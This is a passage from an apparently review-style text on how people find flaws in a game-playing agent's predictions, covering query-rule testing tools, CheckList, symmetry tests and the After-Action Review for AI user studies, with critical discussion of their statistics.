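The developers' script could find every base that regained health, but it checked only that one rule. *Beyond Value* (Lam et al., 2022) describes a tool that lets testers write many different rules and check each one against every prediction in a recorded game. Some of the developers used it on a game that their Tug of War agent had lost. Seven graduate students who didn't know the game then used the tool and wrote 126 rules between them. The method adapts CheckList, which another group designed for testing language systems.

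### CheckList for language systems

Language systems can score well on standard test sets and still fail at simple tasks. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList to find such failures. A tester starts from a list of capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and tries to test each of them in three ways:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
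- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried all three on Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The service misjudged 76.4% of simple sentences with a negation, such as "I didn't love the food". Replacing one place name with another changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. In 34.6% of cases, it rated a message as more positive after the testers added a clearly negative phrase. The testers could write a template with gaps and have a program fill them from lists of words, so they didn't have to write every sentence by hand.

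They then asked the team behind a similar Microsoft product to try the method. The team had already tested its system extensively and fixed many errors over the years. In about five hours, its members devised roughly 30 tests, and Ribeiro and colleagues helped them run about 20. The team found many errors it hadn't known about, though Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many.

A second study measured how much the method helped. Eighteen people with experience of language systems had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template software. These are the averages per person:

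| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

A "bug" here is a test that revealed a problem the test's writer rated at least 3 on a five-point severity scale, so two tests of the same weakness could count as two bugs. Another person later rated the same problems and got nearly identical totals. People with both kinds of help found almost three times as many bugs as people with neither, but most of the gain came with the list alone. A reminder of what to test seems to have helped more than software for writing the tests. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 bugs with the list alone and 6.2 with both kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

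Lam and colleagues kept CheckList's idea of turning a person's knowledge into tests that a program can run thousands of times. But CheckList only compares a language system's answers with its inputs, while their tool checks the predictions inside an agent's search trees. Most of their rules need no new examples, because one recorded game contains a huge number of predictions.

### Three classes of rule

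A query rule describes a mistake as a logical condition that the agent's predictions should never or very rarely satisfy. Each match marks a possible flaw. The tool supports three classes of rule, which differ in what the tester needs to compare.

A static state rule concerns a single predicted state and the agent's estimated chances of winning from it. For example, the agent can't have an Immortal in a lane where it has no Immortal building, and it can't have any chance of winning once one of its bases has no health left.

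A transition rule compares a state with the one the agent predicts will follow it, and can also take both players' purchases into account. One example is the rule that a base can't gain health. A predicted health of 700 is possible on its own, so the tester can see that it is wrong only by checking that the same base had 300 health one wave earlier.

A symmetry rule compares the agent's prediction for a state with its prediction for an altered copy of that state. For example, if the tester swaps the top and bottom lanes, the predicted units and base health should swap too. Fluri and colleagues applied this method, called metamorphic testing, to chess, but here the tester can compare predicted states as well as chances of winning.

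### One rule from English to a highlighted prediction

Suppose a tester wants to check that the agent's top base never gains health. They choose "Transition" from a menu and enter this condition:

`inputState.friendlyHealthTop < outputState.friendlyHealthTop`

"Friendly" refers to the agent. The input state is the state before the wave, and the output state is the one the agent predicts for 30 seconds later. The condition is true when health has gone up, so it describes the mistake. Testers can insert variables by clicking on parts of a diagram, so they don't have to remember the names.

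The tool keeps the search trees in a database, with separate tables for games, states, purchases and estimated chances of winning. When the tester clicks the "apply" button, the tool translates the condition into SQL, a standard language for searching databases. Lam and colleagues write the general form of the search in relational algebra, a notation for operations on tables:

σ_condition (States ⋈ Actions ⋈ States)

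The symbol ⋈ joins tables. It connects each state to the purchases the two players might make there, and then to the state the agent predicts will follow, so each row holds one complete transition. The symbol σ keeps only the rows that meet the condition. A static state rule needs no join, so its search is σ_condition (States).

The tool then draws a bar chart of the number of matches at each decision point. In Lam and colleagues' example, decision point 6 has 17 matches. When the tester selects it, the tool opens the branches that contain them and highlights the matching states in yellow. In one highlighted state, the base has 1,994 health, although it had only 1,991 in the previous state. The tester can enlarge either state to see a small map with the units, and can read the purchases that connect the two states.

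The bar chart answers a question that took the developers much of their time when they browsed the trees by hand, which was where to look. But the example also shows that a match can be trivial. A rise of three points is only 0.15% of a base's full health. When the developers looked for the same error in the opponent's top base, they counted only rises of more than five points. The table compares the two conditions, using the real example and two invented ones:

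| Health before | Predicted health after | Any rise? | Rise of more than 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,991 | 1,994 | Match | No match |
| 1,200 | 1,140 | No match | No match |
| 40 | 95 | Match | Match |

The choice of threshold can greatly change a result. In Fluri and colleagues' tests with rotated and reflected chess positions, 0.09% of cases exceeded a threshold of 0.5, but 20.2% exceeded a threshold of 0.05. Reporting only one of these figures would make the engine look either almost perfect or unreliable.

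Some of the conditions that Lam and colleagues print have no threshold. One matches whenever the agent has lost its top base and its estimated chance of winning is not zero. Estimates of 0.01% and 40% both break this rule, but only the larger one is likely to distort a decision.

### Testing states that never occurred

The tool checks static state and transition rules against predictions the agent made while playing. For symmetry rules, it has to create new predictions. It copies each state and the purchases that follow it, swaps either the two lanes or the two players, and runs the agent's learned models on the copy. It stores the result with a link to the original so that a rule can compare the two.

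If the agent predicts that it will have four Marines in the second quarter of the top lane, it should predict four in the second quarter of the bottom lane when the tool swaps the lanes. If it predicts only one, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. When the tool swaps the players instead, it also has to reverse the map, so the agent's Marine in the first quarter of a lane becomes the opponent's Marine in the fourth quarter.

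Chance in real fights doesn't justify a difference between predictions that should match under a symmetry rule, because the transition model leaves chance out. The printed examples of symmetry rules flag any difference, even a small one that may be harmless.

These altered copies can test the agent in situations that the game never reached. If the agent bought all its Immortal buildings in the top lane, a copy with the lanes swapped shows what it would predict for Immortals in the bottom lane. If the agent was losing, a copy with the players swapped puts it in the winning position. But the copies are still mirror images of one game, so they won't contain a strategy that neither player used.

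Fluri and colleagues went further in chess by using a search program that repeatedly altered positions to make the engine's inconsistencies as large as possible. The search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Lam and colleagues' tool has no such search, so the tester's choice of game limits what the symmetry rules can reveal.

### What the developers found in one lost game

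The developers chose a game with 29 decision points. They wanted to know how false predictions had contributed to the agent's defeat. They ran rules for several predictions that the game makes impossible:

| Impossible prediction | Matches | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's top base gains more than 5 health | 26,540 | Almost every decision point after the first two |
| The agent's top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decision points |
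| The agent has Immortals but no building for them | 663 | Three decision points |
| The agent has Banelings but no building for them | 2 | Decision point 2 |
| The opponent's base loses health although the agent has no buildings to attack it | 6,311 | The first five decision points |

The opponent's top base gained health in 25.6% of the game's 103,520 predicted transitions, and the agent's own top base in 2.3%. Lam and colleagues don't explain this elevenfold difference. The game is symmetrical, but the two bases were probably not in the same condition during this game, so the counts don't prove that the agent understands its own base better. A developer could investigate by swapping the players and running both rules again.

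Some of the 26,540 matches come from the same error. At the first step of a search tree, the agent may predict 200 different outcomes from the same state. If the transition model adds ten points to a damaged base whatever the players buy, that one error can produce 200 matches. It may have little effect on the agent's choice, because it changes the agent's estimate for every purchase by a similar amount. An error in a single branch would add only one match to the chart but could make the agent reject its best purchase.

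The total also conflicts with the largest number of transitions that Lam and colleagues give for any one tree. That number is 1,227, so 29 trees could contain at most 35,583 transitions, which is less than the total. The total fits better with their figure of 3,680 states in a single tree, because nearly every state in a tree comes from one predicted transition. If the 1,227 maximum and the number of matches were both correct, the share of matches would be at least 75%. The 25.6% figure is more likely, but it depends on which of the paper's totals is right.

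Of the 663 matches for the Immortal error, 611 came from decision point 29, the last one before the agent lost, where they made up about 17% of the 3,680 predicted states. An agent that expects help from units it can't have may well choose badly, but the developers didn't repeat the search without the imaginary Immortals to see whether the agent would have bought something else.

The comparison with Banelings is more informative about the cause. The rule matched only twice for Banelings, which are cheaper and which the agent bought more often. This fits the developers' suspicion that the agent had seen too few Immortals in training. They could test this by training it on more games with Immortals and running the rule again, but they don't report doing so.

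The last row of the table shows how a rule can change when it is translated from English into a condition. In their text, Lam and colleagues describe a rule that the opponent's base should have full health if the agent has no buildings, but the condition they print checks only the bottom lane and matches when the base's health falls from one state to the next. If the agent wrongly predicts that the base is damaged and its health then stays the same, the prediction breaks the English rule without matching the condition. The condition also sets no minimum size for the fall, so some of the 6,311 matches may be falls of a point or two.

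### Seven students and 126 rules

The developers already knew a lot about their agent's weaknesses. To see how other AI experts would use the tool, Lam and colleagues recruited two master's students and five doctoral students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning. None had used the tool or knew Tug of War.

Each student came to the laboratory for two hours. The session began with a 30-minute tutorial on the game, the agent and the three classes of rule, with one example of each class. The student spent the rest of the session writing as many rules as possible and recording each rule and its purpose in a spreadsheet. They had a handout with the tutorial's examples and some screenshots of search trees that contained flaws.

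The researchers afterwards sorted the 126 rules into three groups:

- 98 were sound, meaning that they followed logically from how the game works. A match for a sound rule is always a false prediction.
- 12 were suspicion rules, which describe what usually happens. A match deserves a closer look but may be correct.
- 16 were unsound, because the student had misunderstood something. A match says nothing about whether the agent is wrong.

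One student's suspicion rule was that if the agent has Banelings and the opponent has bought no Immortal buildings, the opponent's base should lose health. This is reasonable because Immortals beat Banelings, but the Banelings might not have reached the base yet. Lam and colleagues don't print an unsound rule, but an invented example is that a base can't lose health unless the opponent has just bought something in that lane. This is wrong because buildings from earlier waves keep producing units, though a newcomer could easily believe it.

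About 87% of the rules were therefore sound or at least worth investigating, which is a good result for people who had learned the game half an hour earlier. It also suggests that most of the rules didn't need much knowledge of the game. The researchers sorted these 110 rules by the kind of error they would detect:

| Kind of error | Rules | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| One thing changes without its necessary cause | 61 | A win or loss that the state of the bases rules out (26) |
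| A prediction changes when it should be symmetrical | 22 | Base health (9) |
| A value is outside its possible range | 20 | Base health below 0 or above 2,000 (12) |
| A value moves in an impossible direction | 7 | Base health that rises (4) |

Only one rule, the one about Banelings and Immortals, concerned which units beat which, although this is central to the game's strategy. Experienced players might have written more rules of that sort, but the study included none. The number of rules in a category is also a poor measure of how much the agent got wrong. Students wrote just four rules about rising base health, an error the developers had found 26,540 times, but the game has only four bases, so four rules can cover them all.

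### How many of the rules were new

Lam and colleagues wanted to know whether the students had their own ideas or adapted the material they had received. They judged that 5 rules came from the handout, 30 from the screenshots and 76 from neither. These figures add up to 111, although there were only 110 rules. The researchers may have counted one rule twice, or one of the numbers may be off by one. Either way, the share of original rules is between 68% and 69%.

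A rule counted as original if it worked differently from the examples, and a student could produce several original rules from a single idea. After writing that the opponent wins if the agent's top base dies, Participant 2 wrote seven more rules with almost the same structure, covering the other bases and outcomes. Some other rules were new even to the researchers. Participant 3 wanted to swap the lanes and the players at the same time, but the tool couldn't do this, so the participant had to write the rule in English.

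Participants 2 and 6 worked differently. Participant 2 wrote 41 of the 110 sound or suspicion rules, by far the most, and systematically checked the limits of a small set of values. Participant 6 wrote only 13, but they covered ten of the study's 15 sub-categories. Participants covered 6.7 sub-categories on average, and all of them covered at least four.

Lam and colleagues describe Participant 6's 13 rules as fewer than average. The overall average was 15.7, but Participant 2's total raised it a great deal. The other six students averaged 11.5 rules, so Participant 6 wrote slightly more than was typical and also covered more kinds of error.

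Participant 2's approach can be useful, even though it looks repetitive. In the developers' own results, changing Immortals to Banelings reduced the matches from 663 to 2, and changing the opponent's top base to the agent's reduced them from 26,540 to 2,403. Someone who had checked only Banelings and the agent's base would have thought both errors were much rarer than they were. Lam and colleagues suggest that a future tool could generate these variations from a template, which would leave the tester more time to think of new kinds of rule.

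### Rules written and flaws found

The study counts rules, which don't always reveal flaws. If a student writes that base health can't exceed 2,000 and the agent never predicts more than 2,000, the rule is sound but reveals no flaw. This result is still useful because developers can infer that the agent has probably learned this limit, at least for the situations in that game. Gross and colleagues note that many of the relations people can write for metamorphic tests reveal few faults, because they concern trivial properties or allow too much variation.

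Lam and colleagues don't report how many of the 126 rules had matches, or how many students found a flaw that the developers didn't already know about. They confirm a violation of only one student's rule, Participant 1's rule that the agent can't win through the top lane when its own top base has no health. They call the violation surprising but don't give the agent's predicted chance of winning. They also conclude that users found a diverse range of flaws, including previously unknown ones. This may be right, but readers have no list of the flaws to check it against.

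The instructions may also have discouraged the students from investigating matches. They were asked to write as many rules as they could, and investigating a match left less time for the next rule. A developer trying to repair the agent would probably spend much longer on each match, working out how large the error was and whether it affected a decision.

The study had no comparison group either. In the CheckList study, Ribeiro and colleagues compared people with and without help, and their list of capabilities made the largest difference. The three classes of rule in the tutorial may have helped the students in the same way, but nobody tried the task without them. Another group could have browsed the search trees by hand, or written rules on paper after reading the rules of the game. Without such groups, we can't tell whether the students' success came from the software, the tutorial or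 their own training.

Even a perfect set of logical rules would miss many errors, because a prediction can be possible but wrong. Suppose the agent predicts that an attack will reduce a base from 1,200 health to 900, but the attack reduces it to 400. No rule about impossible states would catch this mistake, because the predicted health is lower than before and within the limits, and there were units to cause the damage. Yet the mistake could easily make the agent lose the game. To find it, a tester would have to compare the prediction with what happened, which is possible only for purchases the players actually made.

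### From a false prediction to a lost game

If an agent's prediction breaks a sound rule, the prediction is false, but this doesn't prove that the error made the agent lose the game. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) test whether a gap in an agent's knowledge matters by making the agent obey the missing rule and seeing whether it does better. Their program first extracts rules that describe how a trained agent behaves. For example, one agent for the video game Pac-Man had learned to go north if there was food to the north, a ghost to the west and no wall in either direction. A person then supplies the symmetries of the game, which the program uses to produce corresponding rules for other directions. Finally, the agent plays while following these new rules. If its reward rises, it had learned the right action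 for one direction but had failed to apply it to the others.

Tappler and colleagues report finding weaknesses this way in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks. Their rules are about actions, but a similar experiment would work for predictions. In Tug of War, a developer could change the agent so that it never predicts that a base will gain health, then have it play a few hundred games. A higher win rate would show that the error had been making the agent lose games. If the win rate stayed the same, the developer could work on something else first.

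A planning agent may also make up for some false estimates by searching further. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a chess paper that shares its main title with the CheckList paper, describes symmetry tests that two groups of researchers ran on the engine Stockfish. The second group reproduced the first group's inconsistencies when the engine looked ten half-moves ahead. The engine became much more consistent when they used deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish. For each position, they found a search depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

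More search may help the Tug of War agent less than it helps Stockfish. Stockfish uses the exact rules of chess, but the Tug of War agent would have to base each further step on another prediction from the same faulty model. The MuZero agents in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* have the same problem. With thousands of simulated futures per move, they played worse in the video games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because prediction errors had built up. In Go and the board game Gomoku, where their predictions were more accurate, they kept improving with more simulations.

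### Agents whose states people can't read

Query rules don't work directly on agents such as MuZero, whose predicted states are internal codes that people can't read. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* offers a partial solution by training MuZero agents together with a decoder, a neural network that turns the codes back into a board or a screen. The decoder made little consistent difference to how well the agents played.

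The decoded boards for Go and Gomoku were accurate for predictions a few moves ahead but blurry by 20 moves. Video games were harder, and the ball in Breakout sometimes vanished from the picture. The decoder also did worse on positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely reached. This is inconvenient for testers, who most expect to find flaws in unfamiliar positions.

With a good enough decoder, a tester could write query rules for these agents. In Gomoku, where players take turns placing one stone, a rule could match any predicted move that doesn't add exactly one stone to the board. But a match could mean either that the agent predicted an impossible board or that the decoder misread a correct prediction.

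Rules would also flag some harmless predictions. The researchers found that MuZero's search trees for Gomoku contain moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game is over. In one branch, White completes a row of five stones after Black has already won, and the agent still correctly treats the game as a win for Black. Over 500 games, its estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. A rule against planning beyond the end of a game would flag many of these branches even though nothing in them needs repair. Planning past the end was more harmful in the Tug of War agent, which predicted that it had a chance of winning after it had already lost.

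## Game players following a fixed review procedure

The students who wrote query rules had all studied reinforcement learning. The Oregon State researchers also wanted people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI to find flaws in the Tug of War agent. An earlier experiment suggested that explanations alone might not be enough. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simpler game. Participants saw which parts of the screen the agent was attending to, the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, people's success at predicting the agent's next action varied greatly between decisions.

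The researchers came to believe that people spent much of their effort working out how to examine an agent, so they gave people a fixed sequence of questions adapted from a military method called After-Action Review.

### From soldiers to agents

The US Army devised After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training exercises. Before the review, a leader collects records of the exercise. The leader then restates the exercise's aims and asks the soldiers what happened. The group agrees on an account of events, discusses what went wrong and how to improve, and then plans future training. Medical teams, transport services and fire services have since adapted the method. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit, but those studies concerned people reviewing human performance.

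Because an agent can't explain what it was trying to do, as soldiers can, the reviewer has to work out its reasons from the replay and the search tree. The purpose also differs, since one person uses AAR/AI to decide when to rely on an agent, whereas the Army uses its reviews to help a team learn.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, set out the procedure in seven steps. A facilitator handles the first two, and the reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the central steps with an invented reviewer called Jane, who knows StarCraft II and wants to find out why the agent lost a game. She has reached decision point 12. The opponent has just bought nine Marines in the bottom lane, where the agent had predicted a single Immortal. This is how the full procedure applies to her case:

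1. **Define the rules.** The facilitator explains the game, the tool and how the review will work.
2. **Explain the agent's objective.** The facilitator explains what the agent has to do to win.
3. **Review what was supposed to happen.** Jane says what she expects before she sees the decision. She expects a purchase in the bottom lane, because the agent has to stop the new Marines and the opponent's base there is already badly damaged.
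4. **Identify what happened.** She watches the replay and sees the agent buy in the top lane instead.
5. **Examine why it happened.** She first guesses that the agent has chosen to race for a win in the top lane while losing the bottom one. Then she opens the search tree. Nearly all the agent's options have an estimated 98% to 99% chance of winning, including many purchases in the bottom lane. She concludes that the agent has seen the threat but underestimates how urgent it is.
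6. **Formalise learning from this decision.** She recommends more training on games in which the agent has a large force in one lane and the enemy has a small advantage in the other. The original procedure also asks whether the reviewer would let the agent make this kind of decision on their behalf.
7. **Formalise learning from the whole review.** After the last decision, she looks back over all her answers and describes what the agent does well and badly.

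In the Army's version of step 3, the commander's plan defines what was supposed to happen. In AAR/AI, the reviewer's own prediction takes its place. The researchers wanted reviewers to think for themselves about the right action instead of accepting whatever the agent did. If the agent's action surprises the reviewer, it is worth investigating, but the surprise doesn't prove a flaw, because the reviewer may have misread the game.

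### Two small studies of how players used it

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 Oregon State students who were familiar with real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. Each student worked one-on-one with a researcher for up to two hours, thinking aloud. The students reviewed every third decision in a 22-decision game, plus the last one, using search trees printed on paper.

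Most of the students said that the questions helped them organise their thoughts. One student felt able to understand the agent from experience with similar games, and so didn't find the questions helpful. Some found them repetitive. The researchers coded the students' remarks and found that every student had judged at least one decision and justified the judgement. The researchers didn't measure whether those judgements were right.

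Students in the replay study had mostly asked what was happening, while the AAR/AI questions require everyone to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. As a result, people gave more explanations, but not all of them were sound. Several students were confident that they knew the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two waves ahead and the tree showed no such plan.

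Dodge and colleagues then ran a second study, with 22 students recruited in the same way, to compare two types of explanation. Everyone followed AAR/AI for seven decisions from a game that the agent won. Eleven students, chosen at random, saw a model-based explanation, which showed the search tree with its predicted states. The other 11 saw a model-free explanation, which showed only the current state, the available purchases and the agent's estimate for each. The researchers created the model-free version by hiding the lower part of the tree. Because both groups watched the same agent, the agent's play couldn't explain any difference between them.

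The researchers counted statements that drew on the explanation to say something about the agent's reasoning:

| Type of statement | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, such as what the agent predicted | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent reasons | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw or something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the model-based explanation made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 with the model-free one. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06.

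The reports differed more clearly in content. All four model-free reports were objections to the agent's strategy, such as asking why it hadn't spent all its money. People with the search tree could also prove a prediction wrong by comparing what the agent expected with what happened in the next wave. One participant noted that the agent's prediction about Marines had been wrong at one decision and correct at a later one. This check can catch the possible but wrong predictions that query rules miss.

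Reviewers have to apply the check carefully, because the opponent's purchase in the tree is the reply that minimax rates as most damaging, not a forecast. One participant criticised the agent for preparing for an attack on the bottom lane when the attack came in the top lane, but that preparation could have been a sensible precaution. Even when both players make the purchases shown, a small error in the predicted state may only be due to chance in the fighting.

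Of the 21 participants with usable screen recordings, ten only panned and zoomed and never opened or moved any part of the tree, so they saw only what the tool showed them at the start. Both groups used the AAR/AI review procedure, so the study couldn't show whether the procedure itself helped.

### The controlled study

Khanna and colleagues tested this with 65 people, after a qualitative study with 17 others. Participants needed at least ten hours of experience with real-time strategy games, though not necessarily StarCraft, and the researchers excluded anyone who had taken a class in AI or machine learning. The participants' median age was 24, and 21 of them weren't students. The researchers assigned people to groups by coin flip, with 33 in the AAR/AI group and 32 in the comparison group.

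The researchers ran the sessions over video calls because of the pandemic. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues explain in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* that they couldn't watch participants' screens, so they followed a live record of each person's activity and asked simple questions during the tutorial to check that participants were paying attention. Each session lasted about two hours, including 30 to 40 minutes of instruction.

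Everyone watched the agent lose the same game, which paused for review at decision points 8 and 15. Both groups predicted the agent's purchase, watched what it did, described it and then examined the same part of its search tree for between 10 and 40 minutes per decision. The researchers told participants to report anything they thought was a problem. The groups differed in these ways:

| | AAR/AI group | Comparison group |
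|---|---|---|
| After watching the decision | Said what happened, why, and what they would change | Said what happened |
| For each problem in the tree | Marked its location and answered "what", "why" and "what changes" | Marked its location and severity and described it |
| Labels | Could give each problem a label of their own | Had no labels |
| Order of work | Had to finish one row before starting another | Could move freely between rows |

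The comparison group therefore had both the explanations and the prediction step, so the study tested only the rest of the procedure. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of predicting first on its own.

### Ten faults with known answers

To score the reports, the researchers needed a list of known faults in the search trees. They used the ten natural errors they had collected from the agent, nine of them in exaggerated form. The tree at each decision point contained five faults. In one, the agent predicted 21 of its own Marines in a lane where it had four Marine buildings. In another, the agent expected to win even though its bottom base had no health left.

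Five faults supposedly came from the transition model and five from the value function. The published list appears to swap two labels, because it attributes an impossible Immortal to the value function and a false expectation of winning to the transition model. This doesn't affect the overall results, but it may slightly distort those for each fault type.

Because the researchers had edited the trees, the nine exaggerated faults were closer to planted faults than to hidden flaws.

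### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the known faults that a person finds. Precision is the share of a person's reports that identify known faults. Suppose an agent has ten known faults and a player submits eight reports, two of which correctly identify different faults:

Recall = 2 / 10 = 20%

Precision = 2 / 8 = 25%

If the player submits eight more reports and all are wrong, recall stays at 20% but precision falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. Someone who reported every part of the tree might find many of the faults but would have low precision.

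Khanna and colleagues also gave credit for partly correct reports. A player could earn one point for marking a fault's location and one for describing it, or half a point for an incomplete description. With ten faults, the maximum was 20 points. Suppose a player earns two points for one fault and 1.5 for another, again from eight reports:

Recall = 3.5 / 20 = 17.5%

Precision = 3.5 / (2 × 8) ≈ 21.9%

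Reporting the same fault again earned no extra points but still counted as another report, so repetition lowered precision.

### What the two groups found

The AAR/AI group submitted about twice as many reports and found nearly three times as much of what was on the list. In this table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the procedure had no effect, and Cohen's d is the difference between the averages measured in standard deviations:

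| Average per person | AAR/AI | Comparison | t-test | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 13.2 | 6.3 | t(63) = 5.78, p < 0.0001 | Not given |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | t(55.7) = 4.55, p < 0.0001 | 1.12 (large) |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | t(63) = 2.04, p = 0.046 | 0.51 (medium) |
| Recall, value function | 20.8% | 7.5% | t(63) = 3.04, p = 0.0035 | Not given |
| Recall, transition model | 25.8% | 8.6% | t(51.3) = 4.75, p < 0.001 | Not given |
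| Precision, value function | 10.0% | 6.8% | t(63) = 1.19, p = 0.24 | Not given |
| Precision, transition model | 12.2% | 7.8% | t(63) = 1.59, p = 0.12 | Not given |

The evidence is strong for better recall but weaker for better precision, since the overall p-value for precision is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold and the difference is not significant for either type of fault alone.

Even with the procedure, people missed most of the faults. The AAR/AI group's average recall was equivalent to fully identifying about 2.3 faults out of ten, compared with 0.8 in the other group. The researchers think two hours wasn't long enough.

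More people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found each of the ten faults. Khanna and colleagues say that AAR/AI participants were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault. The odds are 40 to 60 and 10 to 90, so the odds ratio is 6, but people in the first group are only four times as likely to find it. The threefold difference in average recall better indicates the size of the effect.

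Nobody in the comparison group found fault 6, in which the agent predicted one fewer Marine in the top lane in one branch than in two others, although both players' purchases in that lane were the same in all three. It was also the only fault the researchers hadn't exaggerated. This suggests that players without the procedure might do even worse on an agent's real errors than their 8% recall implies. But this is only one fault, and the researchers saw no relation between how much they exaggerated a fault and people's success in finding it.

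### Why the procedure may have helped

According to the researchers, a search tree gives people information but no method for using it, so without a procedure they have to invent one while also trying to understand the agent. The AAR/AI questions provide that method. Answering "why" makes people explain the agent's behaviour to themselves, which education research has found to help learning. The rule about finishing each row was meant to make their search more consistent.

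The researchers also think that labels encouraged people to look for patterns instead of isolated mistakes. Players could write any label, and some wrote only "problem2" or "bored". Others named an idea from the game, such as the health of a base, or an idea about AI, such as a bad prediction. One player labelled a report "number" because the tree gave a total of nine Marines but showed only six on the map.

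Scores correlated positively with labels about AI or explanations (0.54), counting or arithmetic (0.50), and the game (0.46). Other kinds of label had small negative correlations with the score.

These correlations don't show that labelling helped anyone find faults. A person who already understands an error can give it a more informative label, and someone who submits more reports has more chances both to use such labels and to score points. Testing the researchers' idea would require having half of an AAR/AI group work without the label box.

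### Other possible explanations

The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013). Both groups had the same time limits, so the procedure may have worked partly by keeping people at the task. That would still help someone testing an agent, but the study can't show whether players would have done equally well by spending the extra time in their own way. People in the AAR/AI group didn't report significantly more effort or time pressure, although 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete the questionnaire that measured these.

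Much of the difference in recall also comes from the number of reports each group submitted. If the comparison group had submitted as many reports as the AAR/AI group, at its own success rate, its recall would have risen from 8% to about 17%. The remaining difference, from 17% to the AAR/AI group's 23%, reflects that group's higher success rate. This calculation is rough because later reports might repeat earlier ones or concern harder faults.

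The AAR/AI group also had more prompts of every kind, and CheckList had shown how much a simple list of capabilities to test can help. The researchers changed the questions, the labels and the order of work all at once, so their results can't separate these effects. They could have added a third group that answered an equal number of general questions, such as "Is there anything else wrong here?" If that group had done as well, the particular questions and their order would matter less than prompting people to keep looking.

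The scoring may also have favoured the AAR/AI group, whose members wrote more about each problem and so had more chances to earn points for a description. The researchers also used written answers to resolve unclear locations. Two researchers separately scored 20% of the data and agreed on 80.6% of it, but the extra answers would probably have shown them which group a report came from.

The researchers' choice of faults particularly affects precision. They told players that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but gave credit only for the ten listed faults. A player who correctly identified a poor strategy or an unlisted false prediction would have lost precision for it. AAR/AI participants also used about 70 labels to say that something was not a problem after all. If the researchers counted these labels as problem reports, they underestimated that group's precision.

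The researchers cut both groups' trees down to 5 of the agent's 20 possible purchases, keeping every part with a listed fault. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed much of the work that testers normally face. The study supports using AAR/AI once somebody has chosen a decision to examine, but it doesn't show that players can find the right one in a full game.

### Reviewing a whole game

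Tabatabai and colleagues designed a new interface for that problem in 2021. It extends the procedure to three levels:

- **The whole game.** Charts show the health of the bases, the troops in each lane and the agent's estimated chances of winning over time. A form asks the reviewer when something interesting happened and why.
- **One decision.** The reviewer predicts the agent's purchase, watches the replay and describes what happened. A summary compares the opponent's purchase with the one that the agent predicted, so the reviewer can also check a decision without watching it.
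- **The explanation.** The search tree starts with one purchase open and the others collapsed. The reviewer can expand any of them to see the predicted states and then record what seems wrong.

In the health chart, the agent's bottom base starts to lose health quickly at decision point 13. Jane reaches decision point 12 by looking for an earlier cause. In the troop chart, the opponent's advantage in that lane begins around decision point 11. She opens that decision, finds the nine unexpected Marines and then reviews how the agent responds.

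Later, she notices that the agent's estimates swing wildly from decision point 13 onwards, where she finds two nearly identical purchases with opposite predicted outcomes. She thinks the transition model is too sensitive to one extra Marine. The value function could just as easily be the cause, and Khanna and colleagues classify a very similar error as a value function fault. A player can therefore locate an error correctly and still send the developers to the wrong part of the agent.

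Jane's review is a usage scenario, not a trial. The researchers based it on errors they had found in their own agent, so they knew in advance which charts would lead her to those errors. The scenario shows how someone could use the interface, but not how often real players would choose useful decisions or how many flaws they would miss.

### Later work

The same research group invented AAR/AI, built the agent and ran all these studies, so an independent test would be especially valuable. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (January 2022) reported that two of the researchers, Alan Fern and Margaret Burnett, were looking for partners to validate the approach further. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the controlled study since.

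A related project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory applies After-Action Review to teams of people and agents. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's version of Minecraft, in which a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house. Afterwards, the person can replay the game from either player's viewpoint and ask GPT-4, a language model, about the agent's actions. GPT-4 answers using records of the game and a description of how the agent works.

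This gives reviewers much more freedom than the AAR/AI forms, because they can ask their own questions and follow up on the answers. But the answers may be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model used a robot's records to explain the robot's behaviour, and the explanations were clear but not always accurate. A reviewer would need to check such answers against the replay before concluding that the agent has a flaw. The project contributes a tool and a setting for future experiments, but it doesn't test whether the review helps people find more flaws.

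## Users requesting video clips of specific agent behaviour

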